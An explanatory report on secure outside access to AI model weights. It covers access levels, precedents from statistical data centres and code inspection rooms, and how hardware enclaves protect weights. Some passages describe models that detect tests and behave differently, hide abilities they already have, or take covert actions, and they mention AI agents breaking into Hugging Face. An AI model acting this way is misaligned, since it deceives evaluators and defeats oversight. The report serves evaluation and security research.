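# Secure enclaves and trusted execution for outside access to model weights

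## Why outsiders want model weights and developers withhold them

Secure access to model weights means letting people outside an AI company work with the internals of its models without giving them a copy. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and a large language model has many billions of them. Anyone who copies them can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards with nobody watching. The companies behind the most capable closed models (the developers, from here on) therefore keep the weights on machines they control and let customers see only the model's output.

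Evaluators want more than that. They include government institutes, nonprofits, companies and academic researchers, and they test models for dangerous abilities or for faults that the developer missed. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for them to have "appropriate" access, without spelling out what that means. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside testing has gone through an API, the interface by which software sends text to a model and gets text back. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), even the deepest access that OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 was through an API. OpenAI did, however, switch off the safety filters for them and supply a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that teaches a model to refuse. *Frontier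 AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited".

### A model with four weights

A toy model illustrates the difference between weights and activations. Its inputs are *d*, which is 1 when a request concerns poisons, and *t*, which is 1 when the conversation looks like a safety test. The model computes two intermediate numbers, *a* = 2*d* and *b* = 1*t*, and then a score, 2*a* − 5*b*. If the score is above zero, it provides a recipe, and otherwise it declines. The weights are 2, 1, 2 and −5, which are fixed, while the activations *a* and *b* depend on the input.

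An evaluator asks about poisons in a conversation that looks like a test. Both inputs are 1, so the score is 4 − 5 = −1 and the model declines. When an ordinary user asks the same thing, *t* is 0, the score is 4, and the model gives the recipe. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the refusal and may well pass the model as safe. With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the internals, say *a* and *b*, and can notice that *b* is above zero only during tests. With white-box access, the evaluator can change the −5 to 0 and ask again. The score is then 4 and the model gives the recipe, which reveals an ability it already had.

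The same example shows why developers worry. The whole model is four numbers, which someone could copy onto a scrap of paper. Activations also reveal part of the model. An evaluator who knows that *d* was 1 and sees that *a* is 2 has learned the first weight. Recovering a real model this way is far harder. Still, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers inferred architectural details of a commercial model from its log-probabilities, the numerical odds it assigns to each possible next word.

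Definitions of white-box access differ on whether it includes the weights themselves. Brundage and colleagues include them, while Charnock and colleagues instead list what the evaluator can do: view and change the model's internal states, read the gradients (how the result would shift if each number in the model changed slightly) and retrain the model towards an objective the evaluator chooses. They add that an API can offer some of these powers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. If so, white-box work does not always require a copy of the weights.

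### What internals show that outputs hide

The refusal in the toy model has a real counterpart, which researchers call evaluation awareness, where a model detects signs of a test and behaves differently. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI, builds its case on this problem. Anthropic looked for it in Claude Mythos Preview by reading the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, and found open mention of being in a test at a rate of 0.8%. It then examined the model's activations with detectors called probes. To build a probe, researchers feed the model pairs of prompts that differ in the feature of interest, note how the activations differ, and use that difference to detect the feature in new inputs. Together with a tool that puts activations into words, the probes found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%.

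A probe can be wrong because it may respond to something that merely tends to accompany tests, and researchers have no ground truth for what a model internally represents. They can check a probe by steering, which means altering the activations while the model runs and watching whether its behaviour changes. In the toy model, they would hold *b* at zero. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with tests in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent.

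Apollo and OpenAI ran a related experiment on OpenAI's o3 by editing its written reasoning. When they deleted remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing the reasoning does not require access to activations, but an ordinary API does not allow it. Apollo tests models for the leading developers and stands to gain from deeper access, so its policy conclusions deserve some skepticism. The o3 result is still hard to dismiss, since the rate moved in the expected direction both times.

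Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can also help show whether a model lacks a skill or merely does not use it. If brief training brings back a skill that the model seemed to lack, the skill was probably suppressed rather than absent. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, lists suppressed capabilities, covert mechanisms, and hazardous knowledge that the developer tried but failed to remove completely among the things that black-box tests cannot reliably find.

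Access to log-probabilities also reduces the number of runs an evaluator needs. If a model gives the right one-word answer 30% of the time, an evaluator who can only sample answers needs 100 tries to estimate that rate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, whereas one who can see the log-probabilities can read it from a single run.

The evidence that white-box methods uncover more comes largely from models whose weights are public and from developers studying their own models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Access to the weights would also leave some questions unanswered. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into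 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. That presumably applies to white-box tests too.

### How much access, and when

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it and time to work.

| Level | What the evaluator can use | Information about the model | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|
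| AL1 | Black-box: outputs, written reasoning, helpful-only versions, snapshots from training, filters on or off | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, sampling settings, responses of the safety filters | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: also full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct access to the filters | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, release decisions that hang on the results, or cases where privacy-preserving tools can support such access |

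They match the levels to three phrases in the European code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. AL1 and AL2 include at least 20 business days of testing, and AL3 includes more. By this measure, OpenAI's outside testers had roughly AL1 access to GPT-5, but for three weeks at most, which is shorter than the AL1 minimum. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

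Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without much added danger. One of their conditions for AL3, the top level of access, is that privacy-preserving tools can reliably support it. AL3 therefore depends in part on whether somebody builds the environments to provide it.

### What developers fear

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the risks. It is a report for RUSI, the British defence and security think tank, and draws on 39 experts, mostly through three online workshops in late 2025. Google funded the project. The report's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the harm, which would be much more difficult without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm meaningfully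 easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

Read access to a model's internals rates high for risk of model theft and accidental exposure. Someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them, and no one can recall a leaked file. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public file-sharing network after the company had sent it to approved researchers. Write access, the power to change the internals, carries the highest risk overall. It rates only medium for theft but high for tampering with the model, bypassing its safety controls, real-world misuse and access that continues after the agreed end date. A hidden backdoor in the weights would affect everyone who later used that version.

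Ordinary querying is also rated a medium risk for theft, because a competitor can train a copycat model on enough recorded answers. Developers therefore choose how much risk to accept and of what kind, and those that offer a commercial API have already accepted some.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings "merely indicative". Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real-world examples come from outside evaluation. A bigger problem here is that the matrix puts reading weights and reading activations in one row. An evaluator who can open the weight files poses a quite different theft risk from one who receives selected activations through a monitored interface. Write access likewise covers both changes to a model in public use and changes to a disposable copy that the developer deletes afterwards. Most environments in this field are meant to provide monitored access to activations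 and disposable copies to modify. Hurel and colleagues seem to accept these distinctions, since their recommended controls include shielded hardware for weight access, environments that permit no export, and isolated fine-tuning.

Developers also have reasons to withhold weights that have little to do with theft. An evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Close inspection may also uncover improprieties and cause legal and reputational trouble, as Charnock and colleagues note in their September paper on embedded assessments. When a developer refuses access on security grounds, an outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether it fears theft or embarrassment, and better security would remove only the fear of theft.

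### Evaluators have secrets too

Most proposals for outside access protect the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that the evaluator needs protection as well. They let P(owner) be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R(evaluator) the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. If these two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. The problem is mutual if P(evaluator) and R(owner), defined the same way with the roles reversed, also overlap.

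Activations clearly belong to the first overlap. Test questions belong to the second, though less obviously, because a developer doesn't strictly need to see them. But the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds, and the natural way to get it is to watch what the evaluator does, including the questions it asks.

A test loses value once the developer has seen it. The questions may end up in training data, deliberately or by accident, and the next model's score then reflects memory. The makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI tested o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private one, because anything they sent through a company's API might leak. Even if the questions stay secret, a developer that knows the method can undermine the test. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official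 emissions test from details such as steering-wheel position and adjusted the engine accordingly. Test questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also be dangerous to release.

Auditors may have good reason to tell developers about their methods. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers could provide most of that help through extra access and information, though auditors would have to rediscover some of what the developer already knows. Their reply seems right for fixed question sets, which need to stay secret. It is less convincing for exploratory work on internals, where an engineer who knows the model may save the auditor weeks.

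Developers have begun to address the problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot of tests in which the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the test.

### Two kinds of enclave, and cryptography

People in this field use "enclave" for two things. One is a secure facility, meaning a guarded room or closed network where staff and rules control who enters, what equipment they bring and what they take out. The nearest recent examples at AI developers are short stays on company premises. In March 2026, a staff member of the evaluation nonprofit METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Neither visit involved studying weights, and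 at OpenAI the evaluators could not even query the model involved. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the arrangement but judged it short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had promised.

The other kind is a hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a part of a computer whose memory the chip shields from the machine's operator. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed certificate identifying the code running inside. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how AI providers now offer such machines commercially to keep customers' prompts hidden from the providers themselves. Outside evaluation would put the developer's weights inside the enclave as well.

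A guarded room restrains the visitor, but the room's owner can still read the visitor's test. A hardware enclave can prevent this by restraining whoever owns the machine, but it will still run a program that prints out the weights if both sides have approved it.

Cryptographic methods need neither guards nor special chips. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof, for example, to show that a particular result came from a particular model without disclosing the weights. Charnock and colleagues caution that privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. The zero-knowledge auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed also assume that the developer sees the whole audit, so they don't protect the evaluator's confidentiality.

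In May 2026 Singapore convened AI developers, government institutes and academics to agree on priorities for safety research, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting consensus. They found solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure facilities and procedures can make such access possible. The agreement is a little less independent than it sounds, because Stephen Casper, one of the lead writers, also co-wrote both 2026 papers by Charnock and colleagues. The contributors also reported an "implementation gap" between the secure evaluation infrastructure that is possible and what is in place. To close it, they wrote, researchers must work out which evaluations need which level of access, and engineers must design and build efficient systems to provide it.

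## Research data centres and code inspection rooms as precedents

Statistics offices have let outsiders work on confidential records for more than twenty years. Researchers want census returns, tax files and hospital records in full detail, but the people in those records expect privacy. The usual compromise is a research data centre, where approved researchers analyse the records in a controlled environment and take away only their results. Times Higher Education compares such a system to a reference library rather than a lending library. Governments and courts have made similar arrangements for inspecting companies' source code.

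### The Five Safes

The standard way to describe a data centre's controls comes from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to early 2003, when the ONS board received a proposal for a data centre along with four headings for managing confidential data: projects, people, settings and outputs. ONS had added a fifth, data, by 2008. The name "Five Safes" came in the early 2010s. Each heading stands for a question:

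- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: how far can the data holder trust the users?
- Safe settings: how much protection does the physical and technical environment give?
- Safe outputs: could the results give away something confidential?
- Safe data: do the data have the right level of detail?

Green and Ritchie treat the five controls as scales to be set together. A data holder can relax one completely if the others make up for it. Their example is one dataset released in three ways.

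| Release | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | None | None | None | None | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Licensed download | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | None | High: for example, little geographical detail |
| Secure facility | High: human review | High: compulsory training | High: isolated environment | High: staff review every output | Minimal: names and other identifiers removed |

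With open data, all the protection has to be in the data, since the holder cannot control who downloads the file. A secure facility can keep almost all the detail because the other four controls are strict. Ritchie has suggested settling the level of detail last, once the holder knows who needs the data and how they will access it. Sometimes the holder cannot change the level of detail and must adjust the other four controls instead.

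Some organisations have misunderstood the word "safe" in the Five Safes to mean that every heading must be safe in the everyday sense. One UK government body describes itself as "Five Safes compliant", which Green and Ritchie call meaningless because a poor plan can have an entry under all five headings.

### One researcher's route through a data centre

ONS runs its own centre, the Secure Research Service (SRS), and counted 868 current projects there in July 2026. About 1,900 of the more than 6,000 accredited researchers are active at any time, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025).

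Suppose an economist wants to study earnings there. To get accreditation from ONS, she needs a degree with a good deal of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. She must also take a free course, pass a test and accept a confidentiality declaration. Her name then goes on a public register, and her accreditation lasts five years.

Her project needs separate approval. Reviewers check that it is feasible and ethical, the data owners have to agree, and the UK Statistics Authority then accredits it. ONS reports that in the year to September 2026, the median application took 50 working days, including the time researchers spent answering queries. Making the data available took a median of 17 more. A few slow cases raise the averages to 56 and 33 days, so the average total wait for access is about 89 working days, or four months.

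Where a researcher can work depends on the most restricted dataset in the project. For the strictest level, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) requires a safe room at one of two ONS offices, open from nine to four on weekdays, or a small secure booth at a university or similar site. For less sensitive data, researchers may work from their own office or home if their employer has met the security standards. The University of Dundee tells its researchers that this kind of access is free. Researchers may use their phones only to receive login codes, ONS monitors the service continuously, and nobody may connect from outside the UK. Staff check results before researchers can take them out. During one busy period, these checks took an average of about 15 working days, according to an older ONS newsletter.

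Researchers may use machine learning inside the SRS, but they may not export a model file or bring one in. ONS presumably worries that a trained model can memorise the records it learned from. Under this rule, the SRS could not host work on model weights, and an evaluator could not even bring in a ready-made probe.

France's equivalent, the Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD), relies more on special equipment. It installs terminals called SD-Boxes at universities and research centres and connects them to its own servers over a secured channel (Gadouche 2026, *Environnements de calcul sécurisés*). For its most sensitive data, users log in with a card, a code and a biometric check. CASD had 2,216 active user accounts and 1,539 boxes in 2025. For less sensitive data, it is piloting a service that needs no box, only a password and a phone code. Marquier (2025) reports 700 projects and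 nearly 6,000 checked outputs for 2024, or between eight and nine per project.

It is harder to say how often these centres suffer breaches, because the quarterly figures from ONS cover projects and waiting times but not breaches. Assessors do review the SRS every year. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 7 December 2023* (2023) records that they rated nine areas of its security "mature" and six "capable", a lower grade. However, the security assessor worked for ONS, and the panel noted that data centres in general lacked management information. A developer who wanted evidence that such centres do not leak would have to rely mostly on their good reputation.

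### A breach at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, had a well-documented failure in 2026. It originally let approved researchers download data, stripped of names and other identifiers, to their own machines. In 2024 it moved nearly all of them to a cloud platform that restricted downloads of participants' records. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked what was in the files.

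In April 2026 an anonymous researcher reported that someone was offering UK Biobank data for sale on a Chinese marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) found three such listings. In one case, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login to export the data, and in another a temporary employee got in through a registered researcher's account. These explanations come from the institutions involved, and UK Biobank could not verify them independently. It believes nobody bought the data. It closed the platform and in June was still refusing to reopen it without a system for checking outputs.

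A biometric login like CASD's would have made it harder to borrow an account, and an output check would probably have caught the files. UK Biobank already described its policies in terms of the Five Safes, but the campaign group medConfidential points out that under "safe outputs" UK Biobank listed only its review of researchers' publications, which does not prevent an export. The Next Web reports that data had leaked dozens of times before, when researchers published the code that journals and funders require. UK Biobank is now trying to have old downloads deleted, but it has to rely on researchers' assurances and on audits.

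### Sending code to the data

In a stricter arrangement, the researcher never sees the records. She sends code to the data holder, who runs it and returns the result. The nonprofit OpenMined built software for this, called PySyft, and tried it on social media platforms in 2023. The trials were for the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and companies formed after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand to combat extremist content online.

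*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial at Dailymotion, a French video platform. The company loaded a dataset onto a secure server, showing each video's title, its tags and how strongly the algorithm recommended it. Researchers received mock data to develop their code. They then proposed testing whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. They found that the platform's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

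LinkedIn made about 70 million rows of data available in the same way, according to OpenDP, whose software protected users' privacy in both trials. The software used differential privacy, which adds random noise to each result so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. The noise gives less protection as a researcher asks more questions, so the data owner also sets a privacy budget, and PySyft stops returning results when the researcher has used it up.

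Twitter's role is less clear. RNZ (2022) reported that it backed the project at its launch, and Beers and Toner count it among the platforms with similar collaborations. But OpenMined's own account, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, lists deployments only at Dailymotion and LinkedIn, with four outside researchers in total. Twitter probably helped start the project but didn't host an audit.

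The trials were too limited to support OpenMined's conclusion that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems. The researchers studied logs of what the algorithms had recommended, not the algorithms themselves. The companies also chose the data and could refuse any question. Beers and Toner acknowledge that companies could refuse and suggest that legislation may be needed to override them. They also hope that future versions will stop a company from deleting logs or substituting a different model, so researchers in 2023 presumably had to trust that the companies had done neither.

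### Reading source code under guard

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, is a closer parallel to an AI developer opening its model to outsiders. It opened in November 2010 because the British government was worried about Huawei equipment in the country's telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre and supplied the source code, but the government had a large say in how it ran. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* describes the arrangements. The 39 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months to obtain, and could do their core work only on the premises. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the programme of work. The NCSC's head chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and Ernst & Young audited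 the centre's independence from Huawei every year.

The inspectors found flaws. They produced 30 reports in 2020, and one vulnerability from 2019 was "of national significance", according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. Engineers fixed it before anyone could exploit it.

Inspectors found it much harder to show that the code in Banbury was the code in the networks. A compiler turns source code into the binary file that the equipment runs. To confirm a match, inspectors have to compile the source themselves and get the same binary as the one in use. In 2019 they could not do this properly, so Huawei could in theory have given them a clean version and installed one with a backdoor, as Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explained. Capacity Media reported that the NCSC wanted the centre to be able to make the comparison routinely. By the end of 2020,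 ten years after the centre opened, Huawei had met the standard for eight product builds and had promised to meet it for all its new official releases.

Li and Soo reported in 2019 that the board could give only "limited assurance" that the risks were under control, although it ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects. Huawei fixed the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020, but the board saw "no overall improvement" that year in its software engineering and security. The government has since disbanded the oversight committee, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

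Microsoft and the Russian security company Kaspersky have opened their own inspection rooms, called "transparency centres", where governments can examine source code on the companies' terms. Someone who visits for a few days presumably has to take more on trust than the permanent staff in Banbury did.

Courts use a similar arrangement in lawsuits. Under the federal court in Northern California's model order for patent cases, the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer with no internet connection and may ask for paper copies of limited portions. Litigants have adapted the idea to AI training data. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, the company provided two virtual machines on which the newspaper's experts could search the data. The experts kept their work on these machines, which OpenAI controlled, and in November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told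 the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the search results on one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders. It blamed the loss on a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested.

### Weights under the Five Safes

Green and Ritchie discuss only research uses such as producing statistics, and say that AI modelling presents different challenges. Most of the framework still applies to model weights.

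Project approval is the easiest part. A panel can judge a proposed evaluation by its purpose and method, much as it would judge the economist's study of earnings. But the company under examination owns the weights, whereas nobody in the earnings data can veto her project. If the developer approves projects, as Dailymotion did, it can reject awkward ones and read the evaluator's method in the proposal.

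Checks on people would have to be stricter than the SRS's. SRS training mostly helps honest researchers avoid mistakes, and suspension is a serious penalty for someone whose career depends on access. The weights of a leading model would be worth a great deal to a rival company or a foreign state, which might recruit an evaluator or plant one. The vetting in Banbury seems closer to what is needed, but clearance takes six months, far longer than the few weeks that developers currently allow for testing, so evaluators would need to obtain it well in advance.

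A room without phones or an internet connection works as well for model weights as for tax records. Providing the computers is harder, because a large model needs racks of specialised chips, whereas the economist needs only a terminal and a modest share of a server. The developer already has the chips, so it is the obvious host. The evaluator's notes and test questions would then be stored on the developer's machines, as the newspaper's search results were.

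The analogy fails for safe data. ONS can remove names, replace exact ages with age bands or leave out small towns, and the economist can still do her work. But rounding a model's weights slightly leaves a model that works almost as well and is almost as attractive to steal, while rounding them heavily or deleting many of them produces a different model from the one the evaluator came to test. In Green and Ritchie's table, weights would be the reverse of open data, with no protection in the data and all of it in the other four columns. A developer can still show the evaluator less, for instance activations instead of weights, or supply an openly available model for debugging code, as Dailymotion supplied mock data. But that limits what the evaluator can find out, and someone still has to guard the full weights wherever the model runs.

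A statistician can check whether any figure in a table is based on too few people, but there is no equally simple test for a file of activations. An evaluator may also want thousands of these files, whereas a CASD project releases eight or nine results a year. Differential privacy does not help much, because it hides one person among millions, and here the secret is the whole model, which is also what the evaluator wants to learn about. Weights are easier to guard in one respect, because they are much larger than a patient's record, which fits in a line of text. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so a simple cap on the size of exports would block the crudest kind of theft.

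The harm from a leak also differs. Leaking a tenth of a health dataset exposes a tenth of the patients, but a tenth of a model's weights is probably of little use to a thief. A thief with a complete copy can run the model, whereas health records reveal only what is in them. A stolen model loses commercial value as newer ones appear, but health records may stay sensitive for a lifetime.

Source code is a better match in this respect, since it too belongs to one company and can be run by a thief. But an expert can find a flaw in code by reading it, while an evaluator has to run a model and often alter it, because nobody can read billions of weights that way. A reading room does not allow either. Matching the inspected copy to the one in use should be easier than it was in Banbury, because a weight file needs no compiling. Two parties can compare a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the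 whole file. The evaluator would still need evidence of which file the developer's public servers load.

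## How a hardware enclave protects weights while they run

A developer can encrypt a weight file on disk and while sending it over a network, but neither protects the weights while the model is running. A processor needs the actual numbers to compute with them, so the server has to decrypt the weights and keep them in memory. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can copy them from there. Anyone who controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one server into several virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer, can do the same. If the host, meaning the party that controls the machine, is a cloud company or an evaluator, the developer has in effect given it the weights.

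Confidential computing lets the processor decrypt data inside a hardware enclave and relies on the chip to keep the host out. Other methods compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, described them as still too slow for large models.

An enclave can hold a single program, as in Intel's older SGX technology, or a whole virtual machine, as in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models in both SGX and TDX. They found TDX considerably easier to work with, but its users have to trust a full operating system, while SGX can run with a minimal one. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs require a virtual-machine enclave.

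### Keys, measurements and signatures

The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns a different set of secret numbers into each chip (Trask, Messing et al., 2026, *Double Blind Evals*). These numbers must stay secret for the protection to work. The chip uses them to derive a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate stating that this public key belongs to a genuine chip. Without the certificate, a host could write a program that imitates an enclave and signs whatever messages the developer expects.

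A different key protects the memory. The chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. The chip's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. A host who reads the modules, whether through software or physically, gets only encrypted data. The host's software cannot read the key, and the chip disables the debugging tools that normally let an administrator watch a running program.

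Memory encryption keeps the host out of the enclave, but the host also starts the enclave and could load a program that sends the weights back out. The developer therefore needs to know what is running inside, so the machine measures the software by computing a hash of each layer: the firmware, the core of the operating system, the start-up programs and finally the application. Each layer measures the next before handing over control.

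A common way to record the results is a running hash. If *m* is the value so far and *L* is the next layer, the new value is

*m*′ = H(*m*, H(*L*)),

where H is the hash function. Suppose the host alters the operating system so that it will misreport the application. The layer below has already hashed the altered operating system, so *m* is wrong before the false report begins. Nothing loaded later can put it right, because nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen hash.

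The chip places the measurements in an attestation report and signs it. On TDX, a separate Intel-certified enclave on the same machine does the signing. The report also contains a public key generated by the new enclave, which keeps the matching private key in its memory. Anyone who encrypts a message with that public key knows that only this enclave can read it. Without the key in the report, the host could show the developer a genuine report from a genuine enclave and then direct the developer's messages to another machine.

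A signed report could still be out of date. The host might save one from when the enclave ran the approved software, change the software, and present the old report. To prevent this, whoever checks the report begins by sending a nonce, a random number used only once, which the enclave must include in what the chip signs, so a saved report will contain the wrong number.

### From a hash to known software

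A measurement shows whether the software has changed, but not what the software does. To learn that, a developer who sees the value 7f3a (real values are much longer) needs to know which source code produces it.

Reproducible builds link the source code to the hash in the attestation report. Normally, two people who compile the same source code may get slightly different files, because the compiler adds things like dates and folder names. A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. The developer and the evaluator can each read the source, build it, and check that the hash matches the one in the report. If only the evaluator built the program, the developer would have to trust that it contained no extra code for copying weights.

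Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. However, every stage of the build has to be reproducible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three stages: compiling the program, packing it into a container with the libraries it needs, and turning the container into an enclave image. Where a stage can't be reproduced, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled file with the source, or adopting a program that an outside party has already vetted. Both seem weaker, since the first depends on an analyst noticing a small addition and the second depends on the outside party's vetting.

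Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers because Intel and AMD do not publish the source code of their processors' internal firmware. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because users already rely on the chip maker for the signature, the host cannot misreport the firmware version, and every customer gets the same firmware, so a host cannot use it to target a particular customer. These are good reasons not to worry about a dishonest host, but they do not help a developer who distrusts Intel or AMD, or who fears that a government might pressure either company.

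### Connecting a GPU

TDX and SEV-SNP protect the CPU and its memory. A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so the weights have to leave the CPU enclave to reach it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for handling this.

In the native design, the GPU or other AI chip has its own enclave features. It can isolate its memory, decrypt incoming data and attest to its state. In the stricter version, only the AI chip can obtain the decryption key, and the CPU passes along data it cannot read. The other version uses two enclaves. The one on the CPU decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the one on the AI chip.

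The bridge design is for AI chips without such features. The CPU enclave takes exclusive control of the chip, and the hardware or hypervisor blocks all other access to it. Alternatively, the whole virtual machine is treated as the enclave, and the chip belongs to it. Data travels unencrypted between the CPU and the chip, and the paper calls the arrangement "not airtight". Someone who can tap the connection could presumably read the weights as they load.

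NVIDIA uses the native design with two enclaves. It introduced the technology with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the enclaves connect. When the virtual machine starts, NVIDIA's driver inside the CPU enclave and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that do not reveal it to an eavesdropper. The CPU enclave encrypts data with a shared key and puts it in a "bounce buffer", memory that the host can see. The GPU collects the data and decrypts it. Each message carries a tag that exposes tampering, and both ends count the messages so that the host cannot resend an old one.

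This detour reduces speed somewhat. A newer standard called TDISP lets the GPU access the enclave's memory directly over an encrypted link. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can use it, but only with a compatible CPU, firmware and drivers. In June 2026, Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, were still measuring the slowdown from the bounce buffer and waiting for systems such as Linux to support TDISP.

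Software in the CPU enclave also has to verify the GPU, which has its own fused key and produces a signed report. The report contains 64 measurement records covering such things as firmware and settings. The software sends the GPU a nonce, checks the chain of certificates back to NVIDIA, checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of those certificates, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values. This stops a host from attaching a GPU that runs outdated firmware or has its protection switched off.

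### What the GPU leaves unencrypted

A Hopper GPU holds the weights unencrypted in its own memory while they run. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced together how the GPU protects them. It sets aside most of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region, and a firewall blocks the host from reading that region. The firewall also hides most of the control registers, the small stores through which a host normally manages the device. When the researchers scanned the whole register space on a protected H100, 99.78% of fields returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what all of those fields do, and Gu and colleagues asked it to explain why they need to be visible.

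NVIDIA relies on a firewall to protect this memory because it is in the same package as the processor. To read the memory directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, an attack NVIDIA excludes from its threat model as too impractical. That may be sensible for a company's customer records, but it is less reassuring for the weights of a leading model, which a foreign intelligence service might spend a great deal to obtain.

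Hopper also leaves NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted. Large models use this connection because they do not fit on one GPU. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a 200-gigabyte model needs at least three. While the model runs, the GPUs mostly exchange partial results rather than weights, so someone tapping the connection would learn more about the evaluator's questions and the model's activations than about the weights.

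Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data sent between them over NVLink. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* states that B200 and B300 systems support this for up to eight GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models across eight B200s with the encryption on.

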